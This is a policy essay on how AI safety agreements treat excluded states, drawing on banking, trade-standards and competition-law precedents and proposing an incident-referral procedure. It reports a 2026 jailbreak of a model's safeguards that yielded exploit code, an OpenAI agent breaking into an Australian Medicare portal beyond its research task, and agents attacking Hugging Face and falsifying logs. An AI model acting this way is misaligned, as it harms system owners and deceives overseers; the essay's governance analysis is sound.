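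Oatley and Nabors seem to explain the accord's origins better than its effects. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, examined bank share prices around 19 events leading to its adoption. Shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32% in total, while shareholders of other countries' banks had no comparable gain. That result is hard to reconcile with a heavy cost to Japanese banks, at least as investors saw it then. Japan had won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. This was valuable during the 1980s boom but much less so after Japanese share prices collapsed in 1990.

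Countries outside the negotiations had a stronger complaint, because the rule treated governments largely according to whether they belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A bank needed no capital for a $100 million loan to a member's government, but it needed $8 million for the same loan in dollars to most other governments, which made the loan more expensive to provide. A reliable borrower outside the group could therefore face worse terms than a less reliable one inside. The revised accord of 2004 used credit ratings instead.

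The two accounts of the accord are compatible. Banks needed more capital, and the countries that set the rule could still arrange for others to bear more of the cost. Similarly, an AI agreement may address a real safety problem and still contain parts that serve other purposes.

### What standards agreements did to excluded exporters

Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, looked for these effects in trade by identifying which industries each regional agreement on standards covered and comparing trade between members with trade from countries outside. Agreements increased trade between members but not necessarily with the rest of the world. Where members harmonised their standards, excluded countries' exports could fall, especially to markets whose standards had become stricter. Mutual recognition agreements promoted trade more reliably, unless they contained restrictive rules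 of origin, which limit the benefit to goods made in member countries. Members then traded more with each other and less with outsiders.

The effect on an outside exporter depends on the type of agreement. Suppose three countries have a strict, a moderate and a lax standard for the same product, and the exporter can meet only the lax one. It can sell in one of the three countries. If they all adopt the strict standard, it can sell in none. If they recognise each other's standards, it can sell in all three, because approval in the lax country counts everywhere. If that recognition comes with a restrictive rule of origin, the exporter can again sell only in the lax country, where it now competes with members' companies that can sell in all three.

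The lax standard may be too lax. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a coalition wouldn't want approval in the least demanding country to count everywhere. The exporter's loss then results from a safety measure, and the members should weigh it against the harm they expect to prevent.

*Saving Two in a Billion* (Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, 2001) compares the health benefit of a planned EU food standard with its effect on African exports. The EU planned a stricter limit than the international one on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, in cereals, dried fruit and nuts. The paper estimates that the stricter limit would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or fewer than one a year in the EU, and would reduce nine African countries' exports of these foods to Europe by 64%, or $670 million.

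This prediction seems to have been too pessimistic for at least one crop. In *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?*, Xiong and Beghin (2012) found no significant effect on African groundnut exports after the EU tightened its limit in 2002. Supply problems in Africa mattered more. Their result covers only groundnuts, but it is a good reason to recheck estimates of outsiders' losses once a rule is in force.

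Most non-participating states don't export AI models, so the trade evidence applies directly to only a few of them. The others are customers, and exclusion would harm them mainly by cutting off their access to models and chips.

### When great powers' standards prevail

Drezner (2007) argues in *All Politics Is Global* that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. He defines great powers as the governments with the largest internal markets, which at the time were the United States and the EU. Other states adjust to their rules because they depend more on access to these markets than the great powers depend on trade with them. The result also depends on whether other states want similar rules.

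| | Other states want similar rules | Other states want different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonised standards that most states adopt willingly | Club standards, which the great powers set in a small body and press on others |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards, with each power recruiting allies | Sham standards, which exist on paper and have little effect |

The FATF's rules are club standards. Genetically modified food has rival standards, because the EU and the United States disagree and each has tried to win other countries over.

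In AI, the United States and China have no common safety standard, and European and American rules cover different lists of risks. Drezner's theory therefore predicts rivalry for now, and club standards if the largest powers agree. The theory needs some adjustment for AI, where market size is only one source of power. Taiwan and the Netherlands have fairly small markets but have leverage over chips that many larger economies lack. The theory also predicts only which standards will prevail, not whether they will leave outsiders better off.

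### Proposals to give access in return for compliance

Some researchers want to use this kind of pressure deliberately, to get more states to adopt AI safety rules. Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an organisation that would set standards for advanced AI and perhaps monitor whether states followed them. Member states might receive AI technology or computing resources, and they might refuse to import AI from countries the organisation hadn't certified.

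Denying access to models and banning imports of them affect different states. A country with no developers of its own loses a lot if it can't get models, but an import ban doesn't affect it because it has none to export. A ban has more effect on China, which has models to sell. A coalition that relied only on restricting access would therefore put heavy pressure on many states that create little of the risk.

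In 2023, before any government had opened an AI safety institute, Ho and colleagues thought a small group might have to deal with urgent risks first, but worried that the group would find it harder to enlist other countries later.

Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set safeguards for frontier AI and check compliance. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency hadn't found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could be reassessed.

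The plan works because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stockpile enough to stay competitive. It needs only five chip-producing governments to take part actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would begin with a registry based on reports from as few as six companies. They would then add records of who is responsible for each chip, random audits and security features built into the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only at the last stage. The restricted chips would be less than 1% of all high-end chips, so most of the electronics trade would continue as before.

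Belfield discusses the risks of smuggling, an unfair hierarchy of states and greater tension with China. He considers smuggling fairly small, but Epoch AI's later estimate for China suggests otherwise. He also thinks large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had no effective frontier AI regulation when he wrote, might resent the limits.

Belfield replies that the existing controls deny China chips whatever it does, while his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This is an improvement if China can use it. But he also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and his plan makes participation in the agency a condition of getting chips. If China can't join, it can't regain access, and the agreement would have the same effect on it as a closed coalition.

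The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes much stronger pressure. It belongs to a research institute whose leaders expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The team's proposed treaty would halt work on superintelligence until it can be built safely. Member states could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have some of their costs paid.

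A state that stayed outside would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of its AI services. If it already had many chips, it could face sanctions and visa bans until it joined. Members could act against any state that came credibly close to superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, first by imposing sanctions and then by launching cyber operations and seizing or disabling its hardware.

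The team favors pressing even harmless states to join because members have to pay to monitor those that stay out, and a member could secretly move its research to one of them.

Whether these measures are defensible depends mostly on the premise that one project anywhere could kill everyone. If that is true, safety depends on the weakest effort, so every holdout matters. A government that rejects the premise would see a coalition claiming the right to attack states that never agreed to its rules. The coalition's technical body could also change the compute thresholds immediately, subject to objection by its council, so a state might become a target because of a limit the coalition had just lowered.

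### Project Glasswing and the June 2026 suspension

In 2026, governments and companies began to restrict access to the models themselves. That April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive use because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The programme, Project Glasswing, started with large American organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

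On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many supply software to other countries or run services such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, which relies on the Financial Times, lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight European countries.

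A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

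Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order came without a detailed explanation. A report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

This was a genuine safety concern, but it is doubtful that cutting off foreigners reduced the risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the American order didn't affect. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government could have answered them by publishing its evidence, but *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) still described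 the risks as "undisclosed" when the episode ended.

Some of the harm fell on allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU was offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. The restriction also covered foreign cyber defenders and safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so the order cut off some of the people most able to check whether the safeguards worked.

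The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to go to a group of American organisations, which the commerce secretary's letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government.

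By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the commerce secretary said the company had also agreed to address security risks, work with the American government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity to it. Foreign users may benefit from these commitments, but their governments gained no right to see the reports or help set the standards.

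The episode may also produce an actual safety standard. Anthropic is drafting a way to rate jailbreaks, meaning techniques that get around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. A jailbreak would score higher if it

- gives the user abilities beyond those of existing tools,
- works for many different kinds of attack,
- takes little effort to turn into an attack, and
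- is easy to find or already public.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that led to the suspension would have scored low on the first two points. A shared scale would have given governments and companies a basis for argument other than nationality. So far Anthropic has invited other companies, but no foreign governments, to help write the scale.

OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 initially to a small group of approved partners at the request of American officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A government can require a test without choosing who may use a model that passes, and a coalition should keep these two powers separate.

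### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the non-binding American-led agreement on AI supply chains, grew from seven founding signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank.

Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes several levels of membership. Taiwan participates without having signed. Indonesia, which has large deposits of nickel and silica sand, hasn't signed and deals with American organisations separately. India was absent at the start, and Bhandari (2026) describes worries there that it had missed its chance, but it signed within a few months. India's case shows that states can join later, but not whether any state could get in by meeting fixed conditions or whether each has to negotiate.

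The group has moved closer to AI regulation. ITIF counts 35 signatories of a separate AI Opportunity Statement, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* reports nearly three dozen for a declaration on regulatory policy, probably the same text. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in part. The ten plan five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy and one on the security and resilience of AI.

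The commitments so far cover supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology, though these working groups could eventually write safety standards. The signatories want to cooperate in enforcing their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control". The effect on outsiders depends largely on how members interpret "undue". A rule against stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would reduce a specific danger, while a rule against selling chips to a country outside the group might only protect the members' commercial lead.

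Even some participants may lose influence. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that American strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that Europe has less bargaining power because it lacks a common chip policy. Several European states have signed separately, while the EU has had only guest status.

The 2026 cases therefore involve both safety and access, in different proportions. The June suspension began with a weakness in a model's safeguards and led to a better filter, but the restriction depended only on nationality. Glasswing limits access to prevent misuse and sets no rules for how developers must test or secure their models. Pax Silica is still mainly an agreement about access to technology and its inputs.

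### A test for any agreement

The older regimes suggest four questions for anyone who has to judge an agreement from outside, or design one that outsiders will accept.

1. Are the conditions published? An outsider should be able to find out what it must do and who decides whether it has done it.
2. Is accession open? A state should be able to qualify by changing its conduct. Conditions such as nationality or an alliance with the right country don't allow this.
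3. Does anybody count outsiders' losses? Members should estimate them in advance and check them later, as researchers did with the aflatoxin limit.
4. Does each restriction reduce a named risk? If outsiders can get the same capability elsewhere, a restriction may cost them a good deal and protect nobody.

Project Glasswing is a useful case to examine because governments may copy it. Chatham House reports that a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI came up at the G7 summit in June 2026. Such a scheme would apply much the same method to whole countries.

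Glasswing partly meets the first condition. Anthropic says that it looks for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners must also meet security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list.

It does worse on accession, because Anthropic chooses the partners after consulting the American government, among others. The 100 million figure also favours large countries and international suppliers. A company that runs hospital software only in Kenya, which has about 55 million people, could not reach that figure however good its security was. The figure describes most partners, not all, so exceptions are possible. But India is the only developing country in the Financial Times's list, which names none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic says it intends to expand the programme's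 geographical reach much further.

Anthropic has published no estimate of what organisations outside the programme lose. The loss may be small for widely used software, since the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws and everyone can install a repair once the supplier releases it. It is probably larger for locally written software that no partner checks, and for organisations that are slow to install repairs. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so these organisations had little time to prepare.

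Glasswing does best on the last question. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and Anthropic said in June that it didn't yet have safeguards good enough for a general release at that level of ability. The danger justifies limiting who can use the model, but not every exclusion. A national cyber-response team in Nairobi that met the same security requirements as one in Brussels would be no more likely to misuse the model. A G7 scheme could publish its security requirements and let any country's response team apply.

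## Positive comity in competition law: the procedure and its record

An AI developer can harm people in a country whose law doesn't reach the developer. Competition authorities, the agencies that enforce laws against cartels and abuse of market power, have had the same problem with foreign companies for decades. One of their answers was positive comity, in which one state asks another to act under the other's law. Anyone who wants to adapt this method to AI can judge it by its written procedure, one well-documented case and a long record.

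### Harm that one authority can't stop alone

Suppose airlines in one country keep a foreign booking system out of their market. The system's owner complains to its own government, whose competition authority may have no jurisdiction over the airlines. Even if it does, the documents, the witnesses and the companies that would have to obey an order are all abroad. The OECD's *CLP Report on Positive Comity* (1999) concludes that in some cases no injured country can stop the conduct on its own.

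The United States sometimes applied its competition law to foreign conduct that harmed American consumers, and claimed the right to do so even where the conduct harmed only American exporters. Other governments objected, and some passed blocking statutes, which restrict the evidence companies can give to foreign authorities. Open conflict had become rare by 1999, but differences over jurisdiction still limited cooperation, for example between Britain and the United States.

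The authority in the country where the conduct takes place can help a foreign authority by collecting evidence for the foreign case, which the OECD calls investigatory assistance, or by bringing a case of its own. A government that disputes the foreign authority's jurisdiction will refuse on principle to collect evidence for it, but may still be willing to investigate for itself.

Bringing or widening a case counts as positive comity only if another government asked for it. The OECD excludes tips about suspicious conduct and decisions to hold back because another authority is already investigating. This definition affects any count of how often governments have used the procedure.

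### From the early recommendations to the 1991 agreement

The idea of positive comity predates the term. In a 1954 treaty, the United States and Germany agreed to consult on request about restrictive business practices and to take whatever measures each thought appropriate. A German official said in 1968 that the clause had had little practical effect. The OECD drafted a similar clause for its first recommendation on competition cooperation, in 1967, but dropped it from the final text. It adopted one in 1973 and kept it in later versions of the recommendation.

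Under the 2014 version, a government should give a request "full and sympathetic consideration". If it agrees that companies on its territory are harming the other country, it should take whatever action it considers appropriate, voluntarily and with regard to its own interests. The recommendations are non-binding, but the OECD's *Modalities for Voluntary Cooperation* (2002) notes that most OECD members had no bilateral agreement to use instead. The 1973 text also let governments bring unresolved disputes to the OECD's competition committee for conciliation, but none ever did, according to a later OECD review, *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*.

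On 23 September 1991 the United States and the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, signed an agreement on competition cases. The term "positive comity" apparently comes from those negotiations. The agreement covers notification of cases, exchange of information, coordination of investigations and both forms of comity. Under Article V, if conduct on one side's territory harms the other side's important interests, the affected side may ask the first to act against it. The first side must consider the request and report its decision, and the affected side may still bring its own case.

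Many commentators treated Article V as a new idea. The OECD replied that its own text was, if anything, stronger, because it said that a government that agreed there was harm should try to remedy it, whereas Article V only required the government to consider the request.

In 1996 the European Commission proposed a binding version of positive comity for the World Trade Organization. A government would have had to investigate within a fixed time and justify any refusal in a decision open to review. Lack of resources would apparently not have justified a refusal. By 1999 the Commission had withdrawn the proposal because governments had so little experience with the voluntary version.

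### The 1998 agreement, article by article

In June 1998 the two sides signed a second agreement, which explains how to carry out the first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of American competition law with the Justice Department, published the text in *United States and European Communities Agreement on "Positive Comity" in Antitrust Enforcement*.

Under Article I, the requesting side must satisfy the other that there is reason to believe anticompetitive conduct in the other's territory is harming the requesting side's interests and is illegal there. It doesn't have to prove the harm or the illegality.

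Under Article II, requests may come from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division or the FTC on the American side, and from the Commission on the European side. A company can't make a request itself, so it has to persuade its own authority to do so. Harm includes damage to companies' ability to export to, invest in or compete in the other party's territory. The agreement doesn't cover merger reviews.

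Under Article III, the side receiving the request applies its own law to the case. The other side can make the request even if the conduct is legal in its own territory, and even if its authority already has a case of its own.

Article IV deals with that second case. The requesting authority will normally suspend its own case, or refrain from opening one, if

- the conduct has no direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on its own consumers, or else takes place mainly in the other territory and is aimed mainly at it,
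- the other authority can investigate the harm fully and remedy it, and is likely to, and
- the other authority promises a certain standard of work.

The OECD found the phrase "aimed mainly at" hard to interpret. If companies in one country fix the price of a product they also sell abroad, it isn't obvious which country's market they are mainly aiming at.

The promised standard of work has seven parts. The authority handling the case agrees to

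- devote adequate resources to it,
- use its best efforts to pursue all reasonably available sources of information, including those the requesting authority suggests,
- report on progress when asked or at reasonable intervals,
- give prompt notice if its plans change,
- try to finish the investigation and obtain a remedy or start proceedings within six months, unless the two authorities agree on another period,
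- report its results and take the requesting authority's views into account before it settles, brings proceedings, chooses a remedy or closes the case, and
- comply with any reasonable request.

Confidential information may pass to the requesting authority only if its source consents. Article V then limits its use to carrying out the agreement, unless the supplying authority and the original source both agree otherwise. Companies in a merger often consent because it speeds up approval. A company under investigation for a cartel has less reason to consent, since cooperation between authorities may lead to several penalties instead of one.

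The remaining articles state that the 1991 agreement stays in force, that neither side has to change its laws, and that either can leave with 60 days' notice.

This formal agreement between governments leaves them a great deal of discretion. The authority receiving a request can refuse it. The requesting authority can continue its own case even when all the conditions for suspending it are met, but must then give its reasons. It can also resume a suspended case at any time. The agreement does not provide for arbitration. The Commission recommended the agreement to European governments partly because it would never have to take a case against its own interests.

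### Sabre's complaint about Amadeus

Sabre, a computer reservation system largely owned by American Airlines, competed in Europe with Amadeus, which belonged to Air France, Iberia and Lufthansa. Travel agents use these systems to find fares and book tickets, so a system with late or missing fares is hard to sell. Sabre complained to the US Justice Department that the three airlines sent it many fares late, withheld some promotional and negotiated fares, and denied it certain ticketing functions. Amadeus received all of these fares and functions.

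In January 1997, after a preliminary investigation, the department asked the European Commission to investigate and sent a summary of its findings. It kept the request secret until 28 April to protect the investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department Asks European Communities to Investigate Possible Anticompetitive Conduct* (1997), explains that the Commission was in the best position to act because the conduct took place in Europe and mainly harmed European consumers. The department itself continued to investigate similar conduct in South America.

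Eighteen months later the Commission still hadn't reached a decision. European Voice (1998) reported that the delay was damaging transatlantic relations, and that American diplomats wondered whether the new agreement, by then about seven weeks old, had any value. The Commission had moved sooner on another complaint from Sabre, about Lufthansa's incentives for electronic tickets, and had issued a statement of objections, its formal preliminary charges, in December 1997.

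In the referred case, the European Commission sent Air France a statement of objections in early 1999. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2000) dates the statement to February and says it covered only a few of the original allegations. *International Antitrust Enforcement*, by Klein (1999), the head of the Antitrust Division, dates it to March. Lufthansa and the Scandinavian airline SAS, by then also a part-owner of Amadeus, then reached agreements with Sabre to participate more fully in its system.

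In September 1999 Amadeus announced in a press release that the Commission had found no infringement "as alleged" and intended to close the case against it (Hospitality Net, *European Commission Rejects American Airlines / Sabre Complaint Against Amadeus*, 1999). On 25 July 2000 the European Commission (2000) closed the Air France case after the airline accepted a code of good behaviour that gave Sabre terms equivalent to those of Amadeus. Agence Europe's *The Commission decides to close its investigation into the computerized reservation system* (2000) links the closure to an agreement between Sabre and Air France.

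Sabre got much of what it wanted from three airlines, but it took three and a half years. The investigation probably helped, since all three agreements followed the formal objections. The airlines may also have had commercial reasons to settle.

### What Sabre wanted to change

Sabre gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in October 1998, while it was still waiting. Its suggestions dealt with delay, poor communication and the Commission's limited resources. *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (1999) responded to them the following May.

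| Sabre's suggestion | FTC's response |
|---|---|
| Agree on a time frame for finishing the case | Yes, with a target date set about three months after the referral |
| Keep the two authorities in regular contact | Yes, at least every six weeks |
| Keep the company that complained informed | In part, because much of the information is confidential |
| Let American authorities develop confidential evidence and share it with the foreign authority | Not possible under existing law |
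| Lend staff to the foreign authority | Not possible under existing law |

The American authorities had also lost confidence in the six-month limit less than a year after agreeing to it. The FTC called it "probably too ambitious", since most of its domestic investigations took longer. Klein thought it unrealistic in some cases, if not most, and preferred to agree on an estimate once the foreign authority was familiar with the matter.

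A missed deadline would lead mainly to discussion of the delay, though the FTC could also set a new date or open its own case. But the FTC expected that it could not or would not bring many, perhaps most, of the cases it referred, because it lacked jurisdiction or evidence. In those cases it could not credibly threaten to take the case back.

### The number of requests

In the same statement, the FTC counted one formal referral in the eight years since the 1991 agreement, the Amadeus referral. The Europeans had sent none to the United States, and the FTC had seen no new informal cases in the previous seven months.

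The authorities were in frequent contact about other matters. The European Commission counted 672 notifications between the two sides from 1992 to 1999, with a case counted twice if both gave notice. About 460 of these concerned mergers, which the 1998 agreement doesn't cover. That leaves roughly 210 notifications about other kinds of case, compared with one request for positive comity.

Later figures are less exact but similar. The OECD's review calls positive comity a "little used instrument". Fewer than 20% of the authorities that answered its survey had made or received a request between 2012 and 2018. Most of those requests were within the European Competition Network, whose members apply the same EU competition rules. The review counts only 12 intergovernmental and three inter-agency agreements that provide for positive comity, while the OECD's inventories list more than 220 cooperation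 agreements in total.

In 2004 the United States and Canada signed an agreement like the 1998 one. They used it in 2016 in a case against Nishikawa, a Japanese car-parts maker that had taken part in rigging bids in both countries. *Revisiting Positive Comity as a Tool to Navigate Cross-Border Antitrust Issues*, in the Michigan Journal of International Law, explains that the US Justice Department took the case because American consumers were the main target, and that Canada took no further action after the American judgment. The case mainly shows one authority deferring to another, which is easier than persuading a reluctant authority to act.

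### Failure, or no need for formal requests

On the simplest reading of this record, positive comity failed. Governments praised it and signed agreements but hardly used it. The law professor Paul Stephan, whose view the Michigan Journal of International Law cites, called such agreements superficial because they express a wish to cooperate but leave authorities free not to. The lawyer James Atwood thought it unrealistic to expect a government to prosecute its own citizens solely for another country's benefit.

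The more favourable interpretation is that informal cooperation made formal requests unnecessary. A Commission official quoted in the OECD's 1999 report said that daily contact with the Americans had this effect. The report describes an investigation of A.C. Nielsen, an American market research company, over contracts that may have shut out its American competitors. Most of the conduct was in Europe, so the Commission took the lead. The United States closed its own case after Nielsen gave the Commission formal undertakings, and nobody had to make a formal request.

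The FTC had a similar experience with Parma ham. It suspected that an Italian producers' consortium was limiting output and raising prices for American consumers. It informally encouraged the Italian authority to act and held back its own investigation. The Italian authority found that the production quota broke Italian law, and the consortium agreed to end it.

These cases show that informal requests can work, but the FTC said in 1999 that even informal positive comity was rarely used. Much of the close contact between the two sides was about mergers, where each authority reviews the same deal under its own law and doesn't need to persuade the other to open a case.

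A better explanation for both the low count and the few successes is that positive comity suits only a narrow range of cases. The OECD's report considers them by type:

| Type of case | Prospects for positive comity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep foreign competitors out of their home market | Good | Ending the practice also helps local consumers |
| Cartels that raise prices in several countries | Limited | Each injured country usually wants to impose its own fines |
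| Export cartels, which raise prices only abroad | Very poor | They are rarely illegal in their home country |
| Mergers | Limited | Each authority has its own legal deadlines |

The 1999 report considered whether the procedure had already "failed a market test". It argued that past disuse was a poor guide to future use, because markets were becoming more global and competition authorities more common and more powerful. Those trends continued, but positive comity remained rare. The report also predicted, more accurately, that the main benefits would come in a limited number of cases.

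### When it worked

The successful cases and the OECD's analysis suggest the conditions in which a request is likely to get results.

- **The conduct is illegal where it takes place.** An authority can't prosecute something its own law allows, however much harm it does abroad.
- **The two countries' laws are similar.** This isn't a formal requirement, and the OECD says that a request can succeed between countries with quite different approaches if the receiving country can provide a remedy. But similar laws make it easier for a foreign authority to recognise a violation and predict the result, and most recent requests were between authorities that apply the same rules.
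- **The receiving authority is capable.** It needs investigative powers, staff and independence from politics. The OECD's review found relatively little evidence of effective cooperation involving developing countries, where many authorities are new and short of experience.
- **The authorities trust each other.** An authority that suspends its own case gives up its best chance of obtaining a remedy itself. Trust usually comes from years of routine contact, which the American and European authorities had and most pairs of countries don't.

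The receiving country also needs its own reason to act. Better competition among reservation systems, for example, would help European consumers as well as Sabre. Without such a benefit, the OECD thought authorities would take cases for each other only as part of a long-term exchange of favours. A small country whose companies rarely cause harm abroad has few favours to offer.

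## Writing a positive comity arrangement for AI incidents

No one seems to have published a proposal to apply positive comity to AI. The seven-step procedure below is therefore an inference from competition law, mainly the 1998 agreement, and no government has tried it. Its deadlines are illustrative. The worked example is a 2026 incident in which an American company's AI agent got into an Australian government website.

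### The Medicare portal breach

Before dawn on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the safeguards usual in public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare website.

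OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, while it was reviewing its agents' past activity because some of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 10 September it emailed a public tip inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

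Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

Australia could examine its own server, but it depended on OpenAI for an account of what the agent did. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister describes the agent's contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". The later timeline includes the failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them. An outside investigator with access to OpenAI's logs could have settled questions such as whether this contact was normal.

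### Steps 1 and 2: notice and request

The first step is a notice that an AI system has caused harm in another country, or nearly did. A company that writes directly to the affected government saves time, but it also chooses the address and the wording. OpenAI's email, for example, described a "security vulnerability" and sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. The company's own government can pass on the notice using a standard form and a known contact, but it may delay the news or play it down. It seems best to make the company notify both governments at once, using a published list of contact offices that are open day and night.

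The members also have to decide which incidents need a notice. Experts who spoke to VOA about the US-China channel expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

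The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A high threshold spares officials many minor reports, but a low one includes near misses, which let them learn about a dangerous fault with less harm than a disaster would cause. Since a notice takes little work, the low threshold seems better for this step. The harmed state can then decide whether the incident is worth a request.

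The second step is a reasoned request. Under the 1998 agreement, the requesting authority must show reason to believe that the conduct is illegal where it takes place. This filters out weak requests, but a government with few AI lawyers may not know which foreign law applies, and there may be no such law. Alternatively, the request could describe the incident, the harm and the questions the government wants answered, and leave the other side's officials to identify the law. Some of these requests will be vague, but more states will be able to make them.

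Australia could have asked American officials to find out

- why an internal agent without the usual safeguards had access to outside websites,
- why OpenAI took until August to find the breach,
- why it then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Canberra,
- whether the agent had entered other Australian systems, and
- what the company had changed since.

### Steps 3 and 4: acknowledgement and investigation

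The third step is for the authority receiving the request to acknowledge it by a deadline. A receipt within two working days is easy to promise, but the request may then go unanswered for months. A second deadline of about 30 days for deciding whether to investigate would prevent that, though a rushed authority may find it easier to refuse. A fixed date for finishing the investigation is less useful, because American competition officials soon found their own six-month target unrealistic.

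In the fourth step, the state that receives the request investigates under its own law. No American authority clearly matches the Medicare case.

| American authority | Law or power | Difficulty in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, with the FBI | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also protects many computers abroad | The main offences require intentional access |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, including conduct in the US that harms people abroad | It would need a misleading claim or substantial harm to consumers |
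| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary testing agreements with developers | It can't compel evidence or impose penalties |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | S.B. 53, the state's frontier AI law | The reporting duty mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks |

The computer crime law comes closest to covering what happened, but OpenAI says it didn't intend the intrusion, and prosecutors would have to show that somebody intended it. Australian law seems to have a similar gap. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law there, although no court has tested this. Federal police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

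One condition for success in competition cases was that the conduct was illegal where it happened, and that condition was probably missing here. A coalition therefore has to decide whether a request can lead only to an enforcement case or also to a safety inquiry. An enforcement case comes with legal powers and penalties, but it requires a suspected violation. A safety inquiry can examine a failure that broke no law, and staff may speak more openly if they don't expect a prosecution. But unless the inquiry has legal powers of its own, it depends on the company's consent.

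The most practical recipient for Australia's request would have been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the technical staff. It could have opened a safety inquiry with OpenAI's agreement and passed any sign of a violation to the FTC or the Justice Department. American officials also had their own reason to investigate. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, so the same fault was already affecting an American company.

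### Steps 5 to 7: findings, reply and freedom to act

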